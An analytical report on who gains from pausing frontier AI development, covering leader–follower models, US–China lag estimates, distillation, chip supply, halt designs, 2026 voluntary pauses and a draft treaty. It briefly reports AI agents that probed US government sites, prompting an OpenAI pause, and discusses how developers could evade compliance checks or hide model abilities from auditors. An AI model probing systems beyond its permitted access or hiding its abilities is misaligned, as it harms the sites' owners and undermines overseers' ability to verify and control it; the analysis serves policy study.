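Statements of concern are easy to make, and the people who make them usually have an interest in the outcome. Cases where principle and self-interest conflict give better evidence of motive. A proposer would be more credible if he supported the rules that hurt his own company most, kept the same position when his company moved ahead or fell behind, and accepted checks by outsiders he could not dismiss.

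The evidence so far does not show whether Musk is sincere or opportunistic. The pause he endorsed in 2023 would not have hurt his new company. The slowdown he welcomed in 2026 probably would hurt it somewhat, which is a better sign of sincerity, but a social media post did not commit him to anything. His company was behind both times, so we would learn more if it took the lead and he still wanted a slowdown. It would also help to know whether he would give evaluators the same access that Anthropic has promised them.

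There is more evidence about Amodei, and it is mixed. Anthropic has held back its next model, and a speed limit on self-improvement would probably restrict the leading company first. But the export controls in his plan apply to China, and his company's leaked bill made it harder for the government to block a dangerous model, four months after he had asked for the government to have that power. The global freeze he said he would accept in December would leave Anthropic in the lead. A harder test of his motives would be whether he accepted a rule that made Anthropic wait while OpenAI and Google caught up.

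Amodei could have asked for more, but that proves little about his motives, because people who honestly disagree about how much delay safety requires would propose different remedies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would hurt Anthropic far more than Amodei's plan. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, while Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely with a shorter delay.

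Anthropic's rank has changed, so the consistency test is somewhat informative in its case. In 2023 the company was behind OpenAI, and the pause proposed in the open letter would have held OpenAI at GPT-4 while Anthropic caught up. Anthropic did not pause, and Amodei now says that the idea made little sense at the time. So he does not support every halt that would help him. But he began to advocate slowing down only once he was ahead, as the lock-in charge would predict, though the models had also become much more dangerous by then. The next change of rank should be more informative. If OpenAI or Google overtakes Anthropic and Amodei then stops supporting speed limits, his critics will have been right.

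Anthropic accepted embedded outside evaluators before anyone required it to. Karpf replies that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for them, work only because the government imposes them. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The law Amodei outlined in November would meet this objection by making embedded evaluators compulsory. Anthropic's leaked draft, a month earlier, had much looser rules for evaluators. The version that Anthropic's lobbyists press on Congress will be better evidence of what the company wants than either of Amodei's essays.

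## When a halt narrows a lead and when it preserves one

Even if we knew exactly what Amodei and Musk wanted, we would still have to work out who gains from a halt. A small numerical model helps. Its round numbers are only illustrative, though its six-month lead is close to what researchers have measured between the United States and China.

### A leader and one follower

Suppose an AI model's capability is measured in points. The leader is at 200 points, the follower is at 140, and each gains 10 points a month. The capability gap is 60 points, and the time lead is six months, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If nobody halts, neither figure changes.

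A capability ceiling forbids anyone to go above a set level but lets developers below that level reach it. A freeze in place stops every developer at its current level. A speed limit slows improvement without stopping it, and can apply to everyone or only to work above a certain level. The table shows where each of these, and a halt by the leader alone, would leave the two developers.

| Halt | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Time lead |
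|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month ceiling at 200 points | 200 | 180 | 20 points | 2 months |
| Four-month freeze in place | 200 | 140 | 60 points | 6 months |
| Nine-month halt by the leader alone | 200 | 230 | Follower ahead by 30 points | Follower ahead by 3 months |
| Half speed for everyone, after six months | 230 | 170 | 60 points | 12 months, or 6 once the limit ends |
| Half speed above 200 points only, after six months | 230 | 200 | 30 points | 6 months, or 3 once the limit ends |

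The ceiling shortens the lead by one month for each month it lasts. After six months the follower would catch up, but it could not overtake the leader, because the ceiling would then stop it too. The follower can overtake only under the one-sided halt.

If a speed limit halves everyone's pace, the follower stays 60 points behind in ability but advances only 5 points a month, so it needs 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's current level. The extra six months disappear when the limit ends.

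If the limit applies only above 200 points, the follower climbs at full speed while the leader gains 5 points a month. By the time the follower reaches 200, the leader is at 230. Those last 30 points will take the follower six months at the slower speed, so the lead has halved in points but has not shrunk in months. Once the limit ends, the follower can cover 30 points in three months.

A government worried that a rival's AI will break into its computer systems cares about the capability gap on the day of the attack. The time lead matters to a laboratory deciding how long it can stop for safety work without being overtaken.

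### One halt, three developers

Suppose there is also a third developer at 80 points, 12 months behind the leader, and the ceiling at 200 lasts six months. The government enforces the ceiling by requiring a licence for any model above 100 points. The second developer has enough money to pay for the audits and keep operating while it waits for approval, but the third does not.

The second developer reaches 200, level with the leader. The third has to stop at 100, although it would have reached 140 without the licensing requirement. If the ceiling then ends and the licensing stays, the top two companies' lead over the third grows by 10 points a month.

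The leader can rightly complain that the halt let a rival catch up, and the third developer can rightly complain that it protected the companies in front. The ceiling causes the first effect and the licence causes the second, so legislators could change either without changing the other, for instance by exempting small companies from the licence. The second company does best, because it has caught its main rival and lost a potential challenger. People arguing about whether a halt favours leaders or followers can easily overlook this company, since it is behind one competitor and ahead of the other.

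### How far behind China and open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many standard tests for AI models, called benchmarks, into one index. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, its researchers took the best Chinese model's score and worked out how much earlier the best American model had been within a point of it. The Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

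For January to May 2026, Epoch AI used the same index to compare the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, with the best closed ones, and found that the open models lagged by an average of four months and 8 index points. The four-month figure comes from a lenient test that counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

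The choice of benchmarks matters even more. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a lag of about two. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones.

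The lag seems to have shortened in the summer. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model six months older. On cyber tasks, it matched an Anthropic model only four months older. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

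Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, then beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a popular public ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed US lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the British and American institutes, found the model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. A follower can evidently match the leader in conversation while still being well behind in hacking ability.

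Reports that give the gap as a percentage make it sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and a "record-low 6%" in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3%, also a record low, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford's April figure was lower than both of these records, so the analysts must have been measuring different things, and their figures can't be combined into a trend.

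A small percentage difference in scores can also accompany a lag of many months, because two models that both answer nearly every question on a test correctly cannot differ much in score. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of difficult science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On abstract puzzles that developers could not study in advance, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI also placed the models on a common scale of ability, on which GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

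A lag of four to nine months is a reasonable estimate from the evidence. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The figure has been fairly stable. In January 2025, Amodei said that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older, according to OODAloop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. This stability supports the model's assumption that both sides advance at about the same speed. The lag may be longer if one counts unreleased American models.

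These estimates would become misleading during a halt. Epoch and CAISI measure the age of the American model that a Chinese one has matched, while the time lead is how long the follower still needs to catch up. The two agree only while both sides move at the same steady speed. In the four-month ceiling, the follower ends at 180 points, a level the leader reached two months before the halt began. Their method would still give a lag of six months, though the follower needed only two more months to catch up. After a four-month freeze, it would give a lag of ten months, though the follower had fallen no further behind. Officials could better judge a halt's effect on the race by tracking the gap in ability.

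### What followers learn from leaders

In the model, the follower gains 10 points a month whatever the leader does. But real followers gain partly by reading the leader's published research, building on open-weight models and distilling stronger ones. The best American models are closed, so Chinese developers can learn from them mainly by using them.

In a November 2024 distillation project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for training an Alibaba model. A Chinese team can reuse such examples many times, which saves computing power and effort.

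In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Its article, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also reports that US authorities' public accusations in September followed talks in Chengdu in July. At those talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

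Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer. The official's account implies that American chip controls would work if the copying stopped, and Chinese developers would like credit for their own work. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

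The effect of a one-sided halt depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader's new work. Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and halts for nine months, and the follower normally gains 10 points a month. If a third of the follower's progress comes from the leader's new work, the follower slows to 6⅔ points a month and only draws level by the end of the halt. If the share is half, it gains 45 points and is still 15 behind. The follower moves ahead only if the share is less than a third.

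However, a leader that stops training usually keeps selling its existing models, which are still stronger than the follower's and can still be distilled. The halt would therefore slow the follower mostly as it neared the leader's level and ran out of things to copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. So a follower that relies on it may catch up with a leader that has stopped but be unable to pass it.

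Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggested this as a possible reason Kimi K3 did much worse on cyber exploits than on general tasks. If this hypothesis is right, a halt could let followers catch up in everyday uses while the leader kept its advantage in the abilities that worry governments most.

### Chips that arrive during a halt

Companies could keep buying chips and finishing data centres during a ban on training. They would lose the computing time they missed, but they would have more chips when the ban ended. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site after a seven-month halt would have twice the capacity of the largest one before it. The first training runs after the halt could be correspondingly larger, so developers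 might recover some of the lost progress quickly.

Developers would not all recover equally after a freeze. Suppose that after the four-month freeze, the leader's new chips let it gain 15 points a month while the follower still gains 10. Four months after the restart, the capability gap has grown from 60 points to 80. The leader might have bought the same chips without a halt, so the freeze did not necessarily cause the wider gap. But even if the lead is unchanged when a freeze ends, it may change afterward.

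Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of China's position. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that its capacity is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch's researchers calculated this from satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures, and what they knew about the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips. They used signs such as moving cooling fans and parked cars to judge when each building had started operating. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

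Horinger grew from 19,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, about as fast as the world record has risen. Epoch expects its growth to slow, with the site reaching only 141,000 by early 2028. One site is limited evidence about a whole country, but forecasts of chip production also suggest that China would remain far behind. Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei's total output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

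Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle, and China struggles to make it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these figures implies that Nvidia's overall advantage would roughly halve but still be about a hundredfold. A two-year halt might therefore help China's chip industry in relative terms and still leave American companies with most of the new chips.

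Chip sales could change this, and much faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If Beijing obtained chips in return for joining a freeze, it could restart from the same capability level but with a much better chance of catching up. The same is true of any follower that makes a deal with a chip supplier during the halt.

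### Work that continues in secret

A freeze preserves the lead only if both sides obey it. A follower that secretly worked at half speed through a 12-month freeze would gain 60 points and catch up. A leader that did the same would double its lead to 120 points. In a four-month freeze, either could gain only 20 points this way, so a short halt is safer for a party that doubts its rival will comply.

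Epoch can tell from satellite images that a building at Horinger is running and roughly how many chips it holds, but not whether those chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs better information to know how China uses its computing power, and recommends "Know Your Customer" rules, which require suppliers to check who is buying from them.

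The chips may not be in China either. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Export law restricts the sale of those chips to China but does not cover using them remotely. Inspectors who visited only Chinese data centres would therefore miss some of China's most important training runs.

Leaders could also advance during a halt. An American laboratory that already has strong unreleased models could improve them further without outsiders seeing any change in its products.

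### When AI speeds up AI research

So far each developer has advanced at a constant speed. Suppose instead that once a developer's model reaches 260 points, it can do enough of the research to double the developer's speed, from 10 points a month to 20. Without a halt, the leader reaches 260 points in six months and the follower six months later. By then the leader is at 380 points. The follower is still six months behind, but the capability gap has grown from 60 points to 120.

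A halt before the acceleration therefore reduces the leader's advantage more than it appears to. The four-month ceiling cut the time lead from six months to two and the gap by 40 points. After both developers have doubled their speed, a two-month lead is a gap of 40 points, while a six-month lead would have been 120, so the halt has reduced the gap by 80 points. This gives some support to the officials who treat every month of the American lead as precious, though it assumes that the acceleration comes and that the leader could safely use it.

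Anthropic expects computing power to widen the gap further. It argued in its May paper that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this advantage will compound as AI models take over research. The leader would then gain speed faster than the follower did at the same level, and the time lead would grow too. But Anthropic also complained in the paper that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research. This is part of the counter-argument, because followers can also accelerate if a leader sells access to the model that does its research.

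Amodei's November outline for legislation would interrupt this process with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect, assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In their model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is trying out would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout the acceleration.

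The same group found that if Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two or three days later, because its research would continue in the meantime. The group thinks its forecasting model somewhat underestimates this effect. In the numerical model, a leader would lose 15 points if it stopped for six weeks, but only about one if it were delayed by two or three days. The forecasts rest on many uncertain assumptions, but they cast doubt on a premise of the catch-up charge that hardly anyone defends, that a halt sets the leader back by the halt's full length. If the forecasts are roughly right, a follower has little to gain when a rival stops training for a few weeks but keeps its researchers and their AI working.

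## Which halt designs favour which parties

Who gains from a pause depends on which activity stops, whom the rule binds, how compliance is checked, and how the pause ends. If a leader can delay a training run by six weeks and lose only a few days of progress, we cannot tell who will gain just from knowing that a company has paused.

### What is stopped

A ceiling on capability favours close followers, who can keep improving their models while the leader waits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something close to a ceiling, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Developers would agree on perplexity limits and not go below them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

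Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the limit but point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. The company with the best researchers would presumably accumulate the most, and could use them all at once when the limit ended. A leader might therefore lose its lead under the limit and then regain part of it afterwards, unless somebody leaked or stole the methods first. The limit would also cover only the early phase of training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing models into AI researchers as good as the best humans. In that case the leader would keep advancing despite the limit, and followers would gain much less.

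A limit on the compute used in each training run is easier to check, but models could still become more capable under it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years under an unchanged limit, a developer could train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. Such a rule would make a large stock of chips less important and good methods more so. That should help China, whose laboratories are short of chips and have had to learn to economise. American companies would keep one advantage, since they could use their spare chips to run small experiments in search of better methods.

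A ban on building data centres favours companies that already have them. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. A moratorium would make existing sites more valuable, and new companies would have to rent computing time from firms that might be their competitors. Among the leaders, a company with enough capacity already running would gain an advantage over one still waiting for its next site. A ban in the United States alone would also let China keep building, though China is so far behind in compute that catching up this way would take years. American companies might build abroad instead, unless the law stopped them.

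A construction ban would take effect slowly, because companies could still put better chips into finished data centres. Over several years it might slow AI far more than delaying a training run would. In one run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, stopping the growth of computing power at the start of 2027 made progress towards automated coding about four times slower. The result depended heavily on when the growth stopped.

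A ban on research would stop the leader from making further advances but leave it with its present models. Followers would lose their best chance of overtaking, which is to invent something the leader has missed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also restrict larger training runs to a list of approved techniques. A leader with a secret method could use it in those runs only if officials listed it, and rivals would then probably learn about it.

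Scher and colleagues think research restrictions are enforceable because few people do the relevant research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and inspectors could interview many of them. But interviews are less useful in a country where researchers might go to prison for telling the truth, so a closed state could probably cheat more easily than an open one.

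Governments could instead restrict a company's internal use of its new models, to stop each generation from speeding up work on the next. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a waiting period that starts when the developer files a model's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code, calculated from the model's parameters, that identifies the exact version. Until the wait ends, the developer could only test that version for safety or continue training it. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90.

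This rule would require a wait before developers could use a model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Its effect on competition depends on which model counts as "the last one". If regulators compare a new model with the same developer's previous one, leaders and followers both wait. If they compare it with the best model in the industry, only the leader waits, and followers can use each new model immediately until they catch up.

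A ban on public release does the least damage to a leader's research, and a rich company can survive longer without new sales than a start-up. Open-weight developers would lose most, since publishing the parameters is the point of their work. Chinese laboratories would have no new American models to distil, but if the ban applied only to American companies, they might gain some of those companies' customers.

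### Who is bound

A halt by one company mainly helps its closest rivals. If the law binds every American company, the halt mainly helps China, and if China joins too, it mainly helps the next closest competitor. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by only the two countries could probably last a couple of years before another competitor caught up.

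Scher and colleagues want global enforcement because these times are short compared with the decades they think a halt might need to last. People who would be content with a six-month delay have less reason to wait for a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with domestic rules, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

Lifland combines the two. He wants to pause AI research and development soon, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This would let an American government limit in advance how much of its lead it would give up. But China would have an incentive to keep negotiating for as long as the pause lasted, so somebody would have to decide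 when the talks had failed.

### How a halt is checked, exempted and ended

Some checks cost much more than others. Filing a hash costs almost nothing and doesn't reveal to the auditor how the model works. Proving that a model is safe before using it takes specialists and time, which a leading company can more easily provide.

Exemptions for small companies are meant to spare them the burden of compliance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply some of their provisions only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether this spares them the burden. Exempt companies may still bear some of it, for example if large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

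An exemption for existing models matters more to the leader, because it can keep selling the best model. Exemptions for military work would help whichever country has more computing power in its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Emergency exemptions can be narrow. In annawang's scheme, the auditor could release one named version of a model early, but only to respond to a specific incident, such as another model causing damage.

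A halt with a fixed end date lets companies plan for the restart. They can stockpile methods and chips, and those with the most money will stockpile the most. If the halt ends only when a safety condition is met, companies cannot plan as precisely, but they will try to influence whoever decides whether it has been met. A company that halts voluntarily usually makes that decision itself.

In the table, E marks an entry based at least partly on observed events, measurements or documents, and R marks one based on reasoning alone. Simulation results count as reasoning. Except where noted, the entries are for the case where everyone, including China, obeys the rule.

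| Design | Leading companies | Close followers | New entrants and open-weight developers | Trailing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | Lose their lead, but may regain some of it afterwards (R) | Gain most (R) | Gain, unless they need a licence (R) | Gains (R) |
| Limit on training compute | Lose much of the benefit of having more chips (R) | Gain if their methods are good (R) | Free to work below the limit (R) | Gains, because it is short of chips (E) |
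| Ban on new data centres | Gain if they already have enough capacity (R) | Lose if they needed new sites (R) | Lose, because they must rent (R) | Stays far behind in compute (E), but gains if it can keep building (R) |
| Ban on research | Keep their models, lose future advances (R) | Stay behind (R) | Lose their best chance of overtaking (R) | Stays behind, unless it cheats (R) |
| Waiting period for internal use | Lose weeks or months (R) | Gain if only the leader waits (R) | Little affected (R) | Gains if only the leader waits (R) |
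| Ban on public release | Lose sales, keep private models (E) | Lose sales and have less to copy (R) | Open-weight developers lose most (R) | Loses new models to distil (E) |
| Expensive audits or licences | Can afford them (E) | Can usually afford them (R) | Lose most; start-ups already complain (E) | Unaffected by another country's licences (R) |
| Exemption for existing models | Keep selling the best ones (R) | Keep selling weaker ones (R) | Must compete with models they may not be allowed to match (R) | Keeps its own models and can distil others (E) |

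Most of the entries are based on reasoning, because no government has yet imposed a long halt on frontier AI. The evidence is strongest on China's chip shortage and its use of distillation, and weakest on close followers, who would gain most from a ceiling.

### The voluntary delays of 2026

Anthropic adopted three measures in November 2026, each restricting a different activity. It delayed the early phase of training its next model from November until at least January. It began trialling a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. It also held back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved.

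*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that no specific incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had joined the stock market 11 days earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Because the company announced the training delay after selling its shares, the announcement could not affect the price it received for them.

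*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The figures differ because Amodei's six weeks is a delay to one model, while the forecasters simulated AI research as a whole, which continues in the meantime. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have discovered since November.

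So Anthropic might release its next product six weeks late and lose customers to OpenAI or Google, while its research hardly slowed. A follower would gain in the market but not much in capability. Anthropic would lose more if the new model were a big improvement that sped up its research.

A waiting period may delay superintelligence by more than its own length, because the rule applies again to each new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

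If Anthropic alone kept to the 14-day wait throughout, a rival one month behind could overtake it, but a rival three months behind could not. The wait is therefore reasonable for a company with a comfortable lead but perhaps impossible for one that is barely ahead. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it could presumably stop if OpenAI got too close.

The restriction on release protects people from misuse but does little to slow a leader's research. Anthropic's own researchers can use a new model after 14 days, while the public has to wait until the filters are good enough, however long that takes. During that wait, followers have less to copy, and open-weight developers face less competition from Anthropic's newest models.

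Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of early training and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that faking such a publicly announced pause would be egregious, and that somebody inside would probably speak out. A third thought people were paying too much attention to the delay, because Amodei's essay also described moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That move might well slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay, since it takes people off work that would continue while training is delayed.

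OpenAI's pauses came before Anthropic's and followed security incidents. During the August pause, OpenAI also shifted resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The second pause began in late September and, according to OpenAI, ended on 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which OpenAI judged for itself, and that it expected to have to pause again.

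*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 11 September 2026) reported that Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power loses less from a training pause, because it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers. This need not have been OpenAI's motive, since the incidents were reason enough to pause. But the same halt can set back two leading companies by very different amounts, depending on what else they could do with their chips.

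OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. Anthropic's latest delay lasted at least six weeks, and its summer pause added several more. All of these pauses were partial and uncoordinated, but each company could slow down knowing that its main rival had recently done the same. Google and the Chinese laboratories were the most likely to gain, but they probably gained little because the pauses lasted only weeks and research continued throughout.

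### A draft treaty between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models could stay in use, and developers could train them further with up to 10²³ operations.

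The upper limit is below the amount of computation both countries have already used to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. So unlike a ceiling at the leader's level, this one would not let followers reach the frontier. Whoever had the best model when the agreement began would probably still have the best one when it ended, and a new company could not legally train an equal from scratch. This is close to what people who warn of lock-in fear would happen between companies.

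Distillation would weaken the lock-in, because a follower could improve an existing model by training it on a stronger one's answers, as long as the stronger one stayed on sale. Training runs below 10²² operations would need no approval, and a project like the one in Shanghai, with its 10,750 examples, would fit easily under that limit. Larger projects would need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors, so Washington could block them.

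Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would affect the future lead more than the present one, since American companies would still own the best existing models but could not use their advantage in chips to build better ones. China would have an equal say from the start, because it and the United States would be the first members of the governing council, and each could veto the decisions of the council and its technical staff.

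The draft would also change who could buy chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another if the chips went to monitored sites, so joining would free China from most current American restrictions. The United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking machines. The draft would restrict research into better chips and manufacturing methods, and the council could cap annual chip production. China could then buy good chips but would find it very hard to develop an industry that could make them without foreign help. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably call that a lock-in, even though the same research restrictions would apply to the United States.

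As a first step in checking compliance, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare nearly all hobbyists. Sixteen would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would stay at the declared sites to check that nobody was using the chips there for forbidden training.

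Secret sites are a harder problem. The council could order an inspection only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspicious building on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely instead on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, and their draft offers whistleblowers asylum. A country with a free press and many engineers who talk about their work would probably find it harder to keep a project secret, so American officials have some reason to fear the treaty more than Chinese officials do.

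Countries other than these two might gain least. They would have to accept limits they could not veto, and those that refused to join would find it hard to buy chips. A European company hoping to reach the frontier would have to stop far below it. Its government might still prefer this to a race it expected to lose, especially if it thought the race could kill everyone.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

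Nearly all these designs need somebody to check compliance. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable. They would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Unlike a government inspector who saw only the released model, an evaluator working inside Anthropic could find out, for instance, whether the company had really planned to start its training run in November.

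Deep access also makes it harder to cheat on a technical limit. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, which would make its perplexity infinite, so a company could build it without crossing a perplexity limit. This trick would be obvious, but to catch subtler ones, auditors might have to examine the company's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

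A leading company may worry that an evaluator will carry the secrets it most wants to protect to a competitor, either by taking a job there or by unintentionally passing on ideas while visiting several laboratories. Followers may worry that evaluators who learned their work at the leading company will treat its habits as the standard, and fail a rival for doing something equally safe in another way. Both sides therefore have reason to worry about an evaluator's ties to other companies, even if everyone involved is honest.

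Pay makes the problem worse. Karpf expects badly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the laboratories, and says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level positions at around $400,000. He also quotes SE Gyges's complaint that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, is understaffed.

Karpf is right that good intentions won't solve this. A public body could collect a fee from every frontier company, assign the evaluators itself and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. No company could then choose a lenient evaluator or stop paying a strict one. But the salary gap would remain, and the waiting period might discourage the best candidates. Amodei's November outline is a partial solution. It calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Licensing gives the government some control over who does the testing, but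 doesn't settle who pays for it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a more basic objection. In a 2025 paper, she and Sarah Myers West argued that decisions about how much risk is acceptable ought to be democratic, but that AI laboratories and AI safety organisations had taken them over and replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones. If so, even an independent, well-paid and honest evaluator could be checking a company against a standard that the industry wrote for itself. A follower would have particular reason to object if the leader had written the standard.

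The objection applies more strongly to some checks than to others. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe needs a standard of acceptable risk, and there is currently no settled one. Confirming that 14 days have passed, or that a training run stayed below a limit, is mostly a matter of checking records. Somebody still has to choose the number, but a legislature can do that in public, and companies have less room to dispute the result. This is one argument for limiting the computing power used for AI research, which Lifland prefers to rules that depend on safety improvements. But a simple limit may stop a safe model or miss a dangerous one.

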